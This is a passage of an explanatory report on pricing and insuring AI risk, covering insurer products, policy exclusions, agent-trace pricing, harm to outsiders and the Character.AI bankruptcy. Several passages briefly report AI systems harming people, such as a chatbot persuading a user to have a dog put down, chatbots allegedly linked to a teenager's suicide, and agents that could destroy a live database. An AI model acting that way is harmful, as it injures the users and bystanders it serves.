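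*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates one kind of failure at a time against a condensed list of six criteria. It finds that hallucination, where a model makes something up, meets all six. This doesn't really contradict the Geneva Association's result, because the loss from a made-up refund policy is insurable even if a failure that hits thousands of companies at once is not.

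There are too few AI losses of each kind to estimate an average. CSIS supports its argument about average loss with a range of costs, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range is weaker support than it looks, because cyber losses also range from a few thousand dollars to billions, and insurers still cover them.

In February 2025, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who influence their companies' insurance decisions, 100 in each of six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, so demand is not the obstacle. But the extra premium may not buy much cover. For the firm paying $8,333 for cyber insurance in the earlier example, 10% is $833, which at a 60% loss ratio covers only $500 a year in expected AI claims. Firms that had already had severe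 AI failures were also more eager to buy, which is consistent with adverse selection.

### Insuring an error rate

Performance tests are the oldest substitute for claims data. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and an AI vendor agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the vendor guarantees it to customers. If the AI does worse, the vendor compensates its customers and Munich Re covers the cost. In a related version, Munich Re pays businesses directly when AI they use underperforms, without waiting for a lawsuit.

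A policy that pays a fixed amount for each AI failure avoids two of the hardest estimates in an actuarial model. Testers can measure the error rate before anyone makes a claim, and because the payment is fixed, the insurer doesn't have to estimate the size of a rare, very large loss.

In this invented example, a vendor sells software that reads invoices. It guarantees a customer that the software will misread no more than 2% of the customer's invoices in a year, and promises to pay $50 for each misread invoice above that. The customer handles 100,000 invoices a year. The insurer tests the software on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds that it misreads 15, or 1.5%.

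The true error rate could still be higher. If the actuary starts with no view about the rate, the test result leaves about a 15% chance that it is above 2%. It would then average about 2.25%, or 250 more misread invoices than the guarantee allows. The expected payment is 15% × 250 × $50, or about $1,900 a year. At a 60% loss ratio, the premium is about $3,200. If the insurer tested 10,000 invoices and again found 1.5% errors, the expected payment would fall to less than a dollar.

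Now suppose the customer takes on new suppliers who send handwritten invoices, which the software misreads 10% of the time. If these make up a fifth of the total, the overall error rate becomes:

80% × 1.5% + 20% × 10% = 3.2%

The software misreads 3,200 invoices, 1,200 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer pays $60,000. That is more than 30 times the expected payment. The test was still accurate, and testing another 10,000 typed invoices would not have helped.

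Engineers call this kind of change drift. If the insurer thinks drift has a 10% chance of happening each year, it should add $6,000 to the expected payment. That total would then depend mostly on a probability that the test can't measure. The insurer could instead guarantee only typed invoices, cap its payments or ask for monthly error reports. The first two leave more of the risk with the vendor or its customer. According to Leung and colleagues, aiSure's published terms include regular reporting and limits on each guarantee, and the price rises with use. Munich Re doesn't publish aiSure's losses, so outsiders can't check how well it has priced drift.

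### Audits and lawsuits

Error rates are less useful for an AI agent that does many jobs, so some insurers inspect how the customer builds and supervises it. Armilla, which sells AI policies on behalf of other insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover for errors, hallucinations and regulatory violations. Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* explains that the company measures a model's performance, safeguards and governance because industry-wide data is scarce. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Its customers must meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check them every quarter.

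An audit can show that one company is safer than another, but an insurer can't set a price from that alone. If auditors conclude that one assistant is half as likely to leak records as another, the insurer can charge half as much to cover it, but the insurer still needs a loss rate for at least one of them.

Testudo instead uses data on lawsuits, though few recorded AI lawsuits involve the kind of company it wants to insure. It began selling cover in January 2026 to medium and large companies that use generative AI. Its policies are "claims-made", so they cover lawsuits brought during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. This helps a new insurer learn sooner how many claims it faces.

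Insurers find it easiest to check AI that the customer controls. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do.

### Pricing an agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each task an agent performs from its trace, the log of everything it did. Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing and deleting, and scores how hard each is to undo and how much it could affect. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero. The scores determine the chance of a loss, and the customer's assets help determine its size. The expected claim is:

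p × v × (1 − ρ) × the average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

Here p is the probability of a loss and S is its size. The insurer subtracts the deductible D and pays no more than the limit C. The customer bears a share ρ, and v measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly the loss traces back to the agent.

Suppose an agent moving a live database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, which would cost $500,000. With a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 limit, the insured amount is $300,000. If the customer bears 10% of that and v is 0.8, the expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000 = $216. The same actions on a worthless test copy would have an expected claim of zero. This difference is the paper's main reason against charging one price per product.

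The researchers tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for everyone differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Few businesses would pay thousands of dollars to insure one automated task, so the simulated stakes are probably much higher than in everyday use.

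The researchers also used the real coding records to simulate stopping the riskiest tasks for review or running them in isolation. This cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% and required reviewing 19% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but reviewed 51%.

These results provide little evidence of how accurate the prices would be in practice. The losses in the test come from the researchers' own rules, so the $569 error mainly shows that the pricing method can reproduce those rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels, which supports the reasoning behind them, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The risk score is also fairly weak. It ranked a failed coding task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

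The method also requires agents to have a fixed job and limited permissions, so that their past tasks resemble future ones. It could suit the phone company's assistant, but the paper rules out using it for agents that set their own goals.

### Silent cover

Most policies that could pay for an AI loss don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Jia and colleagues found that more than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some are probably right. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay if, for example, an AI logistics system fails and interrupts a business.

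Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world and disabled computers at the drugmaker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Merck's insurers had not set out to cover cyberattacks, and they argued that NotPetya was an act of war, which the policies excluded. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could hear the case. The Lloyd's of London insurance market had already told its members to state in every policy, starting in January 2020, whether it covered or excluded cyber losses.

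Leung and colleagues argue that silent AI cover is harder to resolve than silent cyber cover. AI might be the cause of a loss, a tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. A deepfake of an executive could lead to a claim on a crime policy or a cyber policy, and each insurer might argue that the other should pay.

Silent cover isn't always underpriced. If the phone company's human staff used to leak records as often as the assistant does now, the old premium already accounts for the leaks. The insurer loses only if AI makes losses more frequent, larger or more likely to happen together. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover that nobody has priced. AIUC sells explicit cover for agents, so it benefits if insurers and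 customers worry about silent cover.

### The retreat from AI

Insurers can end silent cover for AI losses by explicitly including or excluding them. Many US insurers are preparing to exclude them. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. One exclusion removes cover for all of these losses, another only for defamation and similar wrongs, and the third only for injury and damage from products and finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

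Other insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's applies to directors' liability and professional liability policies. Policyholder Pulse reports that the exclusion bars claims based on any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim that only alleges AI use, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

More than 60 groups of insurers have asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and CSIS reports that regulators have granted over 80% of requests. But approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed for one and then said it had no current plans to use it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force. If each record is one policy, that is a tiny share of the policies held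 by millions of American businesses. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover instead.

The ISO exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) explains that courts read this phrase broadly and require only some causal connection. If a shelf falls on a customer because AI-written assembly instructions left out the wall bracket, the exclusion would very likely apply. If a person wrote the instructions and AI translated them correctly, the exclusion probably shouldn't apply, but an insurer could still argue that the customer relied on AI-generated text. The definition of generative AI is also broad. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), it includes any trained model that can create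 text, images, audio, video or code.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read AI exclusions. She expects the first disputes to involve professional and directors' liability. People who sue have a reason to leave AI out of their complaints, because an exclusion could keep the defendant's insurer from paying. If they do, court records will become an even poorer source of data on AI losses.

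### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

In May 2026, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which AI risks insurers accept. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
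| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not relevant or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The coders used public statements, such as product pages and regulatory filings, rather than the contracts that customers sign. If an insurer advertised cover for hallucinations, the coders recorded hallucinations as covered, even though the contract might contain exceptions. The researchers therefore call the number of covered combinations an upper limit.

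The 52.7% also depends on which products are in the sample. Fourteen of the 26 are AI products or additions designed to cover AI, and four of those account for more than half of the covered combinations. A small insurer's new AI policy counts as much as a type of policy held by millions of businesses. The exclusions may also apply to more threats than the table shows. The coders counted only three threats as excluded by the ISO wording, but they acknowledge that a broad reading would exclude many more.

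An older table gives a bleaker picture but is easy to misread. The Geneva Association adapted it from the insurance broker Aon to compare 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The Geneva Association's published version marks 83 as excluded unless the buyer adds customised cover.

### What a premium or an exclusion reveals

A high premium can mean that an insurer expects large losses, but it can also mean that the insurer has little capital to spare. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the premium is:

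(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

The first part covers the expected claim plus a margin θ, and the second pays for the capital that the insurer holds against bad outcomes. If a customer has no claims in 19 years out of 20 and claims averaging $200,000 in the other, the expected claim is $10,000 a year. Two insurers that agree on this risk and both use a 20% margin will still charge different premiums if they set λ differently. The premium is $32,000 when λ is 0.1 and $72,000 when it is 0.3.

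The price of a policy doesn't reflect losses above its limit. With a $50 million limit, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 million loss costs the insurer an average of $50,000 a year. The same chance of a $5 billion loss also costs it $50,000, because it pays at most $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, but that figure isn't the insurers' estimate of the most it could lose. An executive at Aon, which arranged the cover, says insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that build leading models.

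Competition can push prices down. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude in a 2025 study of cyber insurance that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. A cheap AI policy could therefore reflect an insurer's effort to win customers.

Exclusions are hard to interpret because an insurer may exclude AI risk when it expects heavy losses, can't estimate them, or wants to sell the cover separately. Leung and colleagues treat exclusion as a market response rather than proof that a risk is uninsurable, since other insurers cover many of the excluded threats.

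The range of products on sale isn't a good guide to risk either. A companion study matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products explicitly cover drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because a gradual decline in a model's performance rarely makes the news.

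Exclusions also prolong the shortage of data. An insurer that refuses AI claims has little reason to record what they would have cost.

### Caution or market failure?

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. Insurers may still be right to avoid a risk they can't price, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that their reluctance gives AI companies a reason to develop clearer safety standards.

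In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen describes a market failure. He argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure almost as if it were illegal, so exclusions work like strict regulation that no elected official chose. In earlier cases, such as car insurance, insurers offered cover to customers who met safety conditions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* makes a similar case for requiring AI safeguards instead of excluding AI.

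So far, the evidence fits caution among insurers better than market failure. Few exclusions seem to be in force, and specialist cover is growing without government help. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June. But the market could still fail if insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones, because they would have to charge both the same and the careful ones might decide the price is too high. More data on past losses wouldn't solve this, because a careful customer would still need a way to prove it was careful.

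Allen makes four proposals:

1. **Collect incident data.** Besides a voluntary database, companies would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. **Review the exclusions.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad they should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or is silent.
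3. **Prepare a federal backstop.** The government would pay for catastrophic losses above what companies and the AI industry could bear.
4. **License independent verifiers.** These organisations would check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers don't have to rely on what customers tell them.

The second proposal is cheap and useful under either reading. States already hold the filings needed for the map, and businesses need to know what their policies leave out before they can buy cover for it. As Allen accepts, a deadline might lead some insurers to exclude AI from policies that would otherwise not have mentioned it. Their customers would lose cover they might have won in court, but they would learn of the exclusion before they had a loss.

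The fourth addresses the problem of proving care most directly. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that AI developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a licence, and that Connecticut's law and a proposed one in Ohio forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier idea, funded Allen's paper. The safeguards Allen cites would help, but a verifier could still win business by being lenient. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would reduce that temptation, because the insurer pays when a bad system passes.

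## Counting harm that falls on people outside the organisation

Even a perfectly priced liability policy covers only what the policyholder has to pay, and a FAIR analysis counts only the primary stakeholder's losses. Both leave out harm to anyone else unless it becomes a cost to the company.

### Where the harm drops out

In the payment-processor example from The Open Group, criminals use stolen card details to defraud cardholders. The analyst counts what the processor spends on its own recovery, lawsuits and credit monitoring, but not what the cardholders lose. If a cardholder loses $2,000 and the processor spends only $20 on credit monitoring in response, the analyst counts only the $20.

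Even when outsiders react, the cost to the company may not match the harm. The Open Group notes that malicious insiders have typically not caused large regulatory or reputational losses, because people recognise how hard it is to guard against trusted staff. Identity theft by an employee can hurt customers as much as theft by a hacker, but it may cost the company less.

The Open Group chose this limit deliberately, and it suits a company setting its own security budget. But it misleads people who read the result as a measure of how much harm a system does. Hiding harm can even look like a safeguard, because it lowers the company's expected loss. If the phone company made leaks harder to trace and halved the 25% chance of a reaction, it would save an average of $150,000 per leak, while its customers would lose as much as before and receive less compensation. The Open Group does warn that companies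 that deny responsibility can suffer more, but this applies only if the leak becomes public.

Liability insurance covers still less of the harm, because of deductibles, limits and exclusions. But court awards can be very large. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to Tufts Now. US juries can add punitive damages, so a victim may receive more than the measured harm, though a victim who never sues receives nothing.

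### From the company's loss to society's

Suppose a leak from the phone company's assistant now exposes a file on 10,000 customers instead of one customer's records. The customers lose an average of $150 each in stolen money and time spent sorting out the problem, or $1.5 million in total. To keep the comparison simple, we leave the company's expected loss at $360,000 per leak, although a leak this large would probably cost it more. The $360,000 consists of $60,000 in primary loss plus a 25% chance of a $1.2 million secondary loss.

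Adding $360,000 to $1.5 million would count some of the harm twice. When the company compensates a customer, the customer gains what the company loses. Economists call this a transfer, because it changes who bears a loss without changing the total. If all the secondary loss is compensation, the average figures per leak are:

| | Company | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's primary loss | $60,000 | – | $60,000 |
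| Harm to customers | – | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Compensation | $300,000 | −$300,000 | $0 |
| Total loss | $360,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,560,000 |

Society loses more than four times as much as the company.

The secondary loss of $1.2 million in the original example was only partly compensation. It consisted of $500,000 in fines and judgments, $200,000 in response costs and $500,000 in lost business. A fine is a transfer to the government, and lost business is mostly a transfer to rivals, since customers who leave still buy phone service from someone. But response costs are a real loss to society, because the lawyers and engineers could have spent their time on other work. Including 25% of the $200,000 raises society's loss to $1.61 million. Strictly, stolen money is also a transfer, from the victim to the thief, but few people would count the thief's gain as a benefit, and the table leaves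 it out.

Counting harm to people outside the company can change a decision. With about one leak a year, the second identity check saves the company about $182,000 a year and society about $790,000. If the check cost $500,000 a year, the company would lose money by buying it, even though society would gain.

The company can't correct its figure by always multiplying by four, because the ratio depends on how much of the harm the company pays for. When criminals use a developer's model for phishing and the developer loses nothing, multiplying its loss by any number still gives zero, however much the victims lost.

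### Who gets hurt

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar public collection. Two researchers coded each incident, recording up to two kinds of harm and up to two groups of people harmed.

Most of the incidents hurt people who had not directly or intentionally used the system. They included people who appeared in deepfakes without their knowledge, and magazine editors who closed their online submission forms after receiving a flood of poor AI-written work. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, which occurred in 108 incidents.

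People harmed by a product they never used have little power over the company, because they can't take their business elsewhere as an unhappy customer could. Li and colleagues see this as a breakdown of accountability, because users get the benefits at relatively little risk while others bear most of the harm.

The researchers recorded lost money or earnings as a main harm in only 52 incidents, about one in ten. They recorded sexualisation in 46 and loss of life in five. An analyst who counted only financial losses would miss the main harms in most of the incidents.

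These numbers share the reporting bias of other incident counts. For example, people who use AI at work without permission tend to hide it. When a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed someone was. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for instance, they treated the decision as a mistake. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the most severe, judged partly by how many people were affected. That rule favours harm to the public over harm to a single user, so it may exaggerate the share of incidents that hurt outsiders.

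An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which Li and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for AI in general. In the vast majority of its 639 incidents, the person harmed was the one using the system. Generative AI may be different, since someone can use it to make a deepfake of a stranger. The methods may also explain some of the difference, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand. The disagreement matters less than it seems for a developer's FAIR analysis, because the developer's ordinary users are also outside the company and the analysis treats their losses the same way as those of other outsiders.

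### Making the public the primary stakeholder

One fix is to keep FAIR's calculations but change whose losses the analyst counts. For example, a regulator could make the public the primary stakeholder and treat people's savings as the asset.

In the phishing case, suppose the regulator finds that 20,000 people a year lose an average of $1,500 each to messages written with the developer's model, for a total of $30 million. If criminals writing their own messages would have fooled 15,000 people, the model adds 5,000 thefts, or $7.5 million a year, though the developer's own analysis might show no loss.

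The calculation is simple, but the regulator would struggle to get the data for it. The developer can see what people ask its model to write, while banks and police hear about the thefts, so the regulator would need information from all of them. It would also have to estimate how many thefts would have happened without the model.

FAIR's loss categories would also need to change. The Open Group says its six forms of loss "completely describe possible losses", but it designed them for organisations. An analyst can record a victim's stolen savings as a replacement cost and missed work as lost productivity, but pain, grief and humiliation don't fit any of the six forms.

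A public analysis also gives the developer no financial reason to act, since the developer's own expected loss stays the same. It is most useful to someone who already answers to the public, such as a regulator considering a new rule or a government agency buying an AI system. There is some precedent for using FAIR in a wider decision. A 2017 analysis published by The Open Group compared the security and privacy risks with the likely benefits of connecting home dialysis machines in Norway to hospitals online.

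### Valuing death, injury and lost privacy

Regulators have long put money values on harms that have no market price. For deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies have generally used values above $10 million in recent years. They often value an injury as a fraction of that amount, based on its severity.

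These values let an analyst count deaths that never lead to a lawsuit. Suppose hospitals use an AI system to assess a million patients a year, and one patient in 200,000 dies because the system wrongly sent them home. At $10 million per death, the five deaths are a loss of $50 million. If only one family sues successfully and receives $4 million, the developer's analysis might include only that payment.

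The values fit some AI harms better than others. Researchers derive many of them from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, but a misdiagnosed patient or the subject of a deepfake didn't accept a risk in return for money. Basing the values on each person's willingness to pay would also value poor people's lives less, which is one reason agencies use a single value for everyone.

Privacy has no comparable standard value. People usually demand much more money to give up their privacy than they would pay to protect it, so the estimate depends on which of the two they are asked about. If each of the phone company's 10,000 customers values the lost privacy at $10, society's loss per leak rises from $1.56 million to $1.66 million. At $500 each, it rises to $6.56 million.

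An analyst doesn't always have to settle on a value for lost privacy. The $500,000 identity check is worth buying for society at either value, and even if lost privacy is valued at zero. If the check cost $2 million a year, whether it was worth buying would depend on the value of privacy.

### Making companies pay for the harm they cause

If the law made companies pay for all the harm they cause, their own FAIR analyses would include that harm. Such analyses would have an advantage over public ones, because the company usually knows its system best and can change it.

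Ordering the phone company to pay $1.5 million whenever customers win in court would not be enough. If customers sue and win after only one leak in four, the expected payment is $375,000. To make it equal the harm, the court would have to award four times as much:

25% × $6 million = $1.5 million

Adding the $60,000 primary loss gives $1.56 million, the same as society's loss. The company would then want to buy the $500,000 identity check in its own financial interest.

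This works only if a court can estimate the chance that victims win and that chance is above zero. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn which company's software produced it, and raising the award doesn't make a company pay for harm that nobody can trace to it.

The law also protects some defendants. In the United States, online platforms are immune from most claims over what their users post, so a site that hosts a damaging deepfake may owe the victim nothing even if the harm is easy to prove. Governments are immune from many lawsuits too, which matters when a public agency uses AI to decide who receives welfare.

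Large awards also work only if the company can pay them. If the phone company could pay at most $2 million, its expected loss would be $60,000 + 25% × $2 million = $560,000, about a third of society's loss, even if the award were raised above $6 million.

### When the company can't pay: Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts its assets at between $50 million and $100 million,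 and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The article also cites figures that 404 Media found in the chief executive's declaration, which show that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It might well have failed without any lawsuits, but people with claims against it face the same shortage of money whatever the cause.

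Character.ai wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company names a buyer that bid more than $32 million for the platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

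If the court approves the sale on those terms, the chatbots can continue under a new owner that generally won't inherit the old claims. People with unsettled claims would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, alongside its other creditors. It isn't clear how much they would get, and the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't cover how the court will treat the lawsuits. For example, if creditors were owed $150 million and shared $52 million in proportion to their claims, each would receive about 35 cents on the dollar, before deducting the costs of the bankruptcy.

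A company can lose no more than it has, which caps the losses in its own risk analysis. If it has $75 million to lose, causing $100 million of harm costs its owners the same as causing $10 billion. Its loss exceedance curve stops at the point where the company fails, even if the harm to other people is far greater.

The sale may also affect users' privacy. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, DC, asked the court to protect users' private chats. The company says that it isn't selling the chats to a data buyer, that the chats will move with the platform so users can keep their accounts, and that the data of users under 18 will not transfer. If the new owner misused the chats, users would lose privacy, and many would struggle to prove a financial loss.

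Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when a company fails, but only up to the policy limit. Some AI companies that couldn't buy enough cover have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to Tufts Now. That would protect victims only if other creditors couldn't claim the money in a bankruptcy.

### Should rights have a price?

Some people object to putting a money value on rights. If an analyst values unfair treatment at $5,000 per person, a company might treat that as the fee for discriminating. The calculation can also fail to count the discrimination. Suppose a hiring system unfairly rejects an older applicant for a $60,000-a-year job and a younger applicant gets it. The younger applicant gains what the older one loses, so the net loss to society appears to be zero.

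Enríquez's method of pricing discrimination through expected fines doesn't solve this, because it counts only the cases that a regulator punishes. A better approach is to report the rights violations separately, next to the money figure. In this invented example, an employer has three options:

| Option | Annual cost | Applicants unfairly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system as it is | $200,000 | 400 |
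| Retrain the system | $350,000 | 40 |
| Have staff review every application | $900,000 | 10 |

A regulator could set a limit of 50 unfair rejections, and the employer would then choose retraining, the cheapest option that meets the limit. Nobody has to put a dollar value on an unfair rejection. When harms vary in seriousness, the analyst can count the people harmed at each of several defined levels. Adding or multiplying those levels would bring back the problems of the heat map.

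Putting harm and money on separate scales still leaves a trade-off between them. Moving from retraining to staff review would prevent 30 more unfair rejections for an extra $550,000, or about $18,000 each. A regulator that accepts retraining has decided that preventing those rejections isn't worth the extra money. The table at least shows how many people that decision affects, and the regulator has to defend it openly.

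## Estimating harm that is spread thinly and has no single loss event

An employer can count unfair rejections, even if nobody puts a price on them, because each happens to one applicant on one date. Other AI harms develop gradually and have no specific date. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may lose touch with friends, and a doctor who relies on AI may get worse at working without it.

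### Why the analysis stalls at the first step

The Open Group says that scoping an analysis means identifying "a countable, easily understandable Loss Event". Without one, a FAIR analyst has no frequency to estimate. Breaking frequency into its component factors doesn't help, because those are also counts of contacts and attempts, or the share of them that succeed. Insurers have a similar problem, since they need a date to know which year's policy covers a claim.

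An analyst can make a gradual harm countable by setting a threshold, for example by calling users "dependent" once they reach a certain score on a questionnaire. The count then depends heavily on the threshold. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but an analyst estimating how many users are dependent could use either, and the first is about 500 times the second.

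Methods designed for AI have the same limit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI estimate how often a harmful chain of events begins, which requires a starting event they can count. They don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. Incident databases also miss these harms. Simon Mylius, one of the MIT researchers who rate AI incidents by severity, told Booth that misinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in a single incident but add up to significant harm.

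### Small losses, gradual harm and damage to institutions

Some thinly spread harm can still be counted. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges two million customers by $3 each. Hardly anyone would sue over $3, but each wrong bill is a loss event, and the total is $6 million. FAIR and frequency-severity models can both estimate this loss if the analyst uses billing records instead of insurance claims.

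Slightly biased decisions are harder to count. Suppose a lender's AI refuses 12% of applicants from one group and 10% of otherwise similar applicants from another. If 100,000 people from the first group apply, about 2,000 of the refusals are due to bias. The analyst can estimate that number by comparing the groups, but can't tell which 2,000 people would otherwise have had a loan.

Estimating AI's contribution to skill loss and emotional dependence also requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. A doctor's performance or a user's mood can be measured, but many things besides AI affect both. FAIR and claims data can't separate AI's effect from the others, whereas epidemiology has methods for doing so.

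Damage to shared institutions, such as lost public trust in courts or the news, is the hardest to estimate. It affects even people who never use AI, so it is difficult to find an unaffected group for comparison.

### Counting extra cases

Epidemiologists compare how often an outcome occurs among people exposed to something and among similar people who weren't. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the outcome is 5% more common among exposed people.

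In this invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot. Each year, 1 in 1,000 similar people who don't use it need hospital treatment for depression. If the chatbot raises that risk by 5%, the number of extra cases a year is:

100 million × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000

The number of extra cases of harm per year can replace loss event frequency in an analysis that makes the public the primary stakeholder. If each case costs $20,000 in treatment and lost earnings, 5,000 extra cases a year cost $100 million.

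| Relative risk | Cases among users | Extra cases | Chance that one user's case is due to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95,000 | −5,000 | – |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.05 | 105,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% |
| 1.15 | 115,000 | 15,000 | 13% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

If the best study only narrows the relative risk to between 0.95 and 1.15, the chatbot could be doing anything from preventing 5,000 cases a year to causing 15,000. The annual result could range from a $100 million benefit to a $300 million loss.

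Even a large study can produce a range that wide. Researchers would have to follow about 840,000 users and as many non-users for a year to get it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true relative risk of 1.05, they would need about 6.4 million people in each group. Studies of common outcomes need far fewer people. If a quarter of non-users had the outcome, about 19,000 people in each group would give the same chance of detection.

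### Why lawsuits may show almost nothing

At a relative risk of 1.05, 105,000 users need hospital treatment, and 5,000 of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. Nobody can tell which 5,000. For any one of these patients, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is 5,000 / 105,000, or about 4.8%. The general formula is:

(relative risk − 1) / relative risk

US civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the only evidence is statistical, that requires a relative risk above 2. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) point out in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for US judges, that a company may therefore have to pay for every case, including those it didn't cause, if its product slightly more than doubles a risk, but for none if the increase is smaller. In the example, the developer could cause $100 million of harm a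 year without paying anything, and its insurer would have no claims to learn from.

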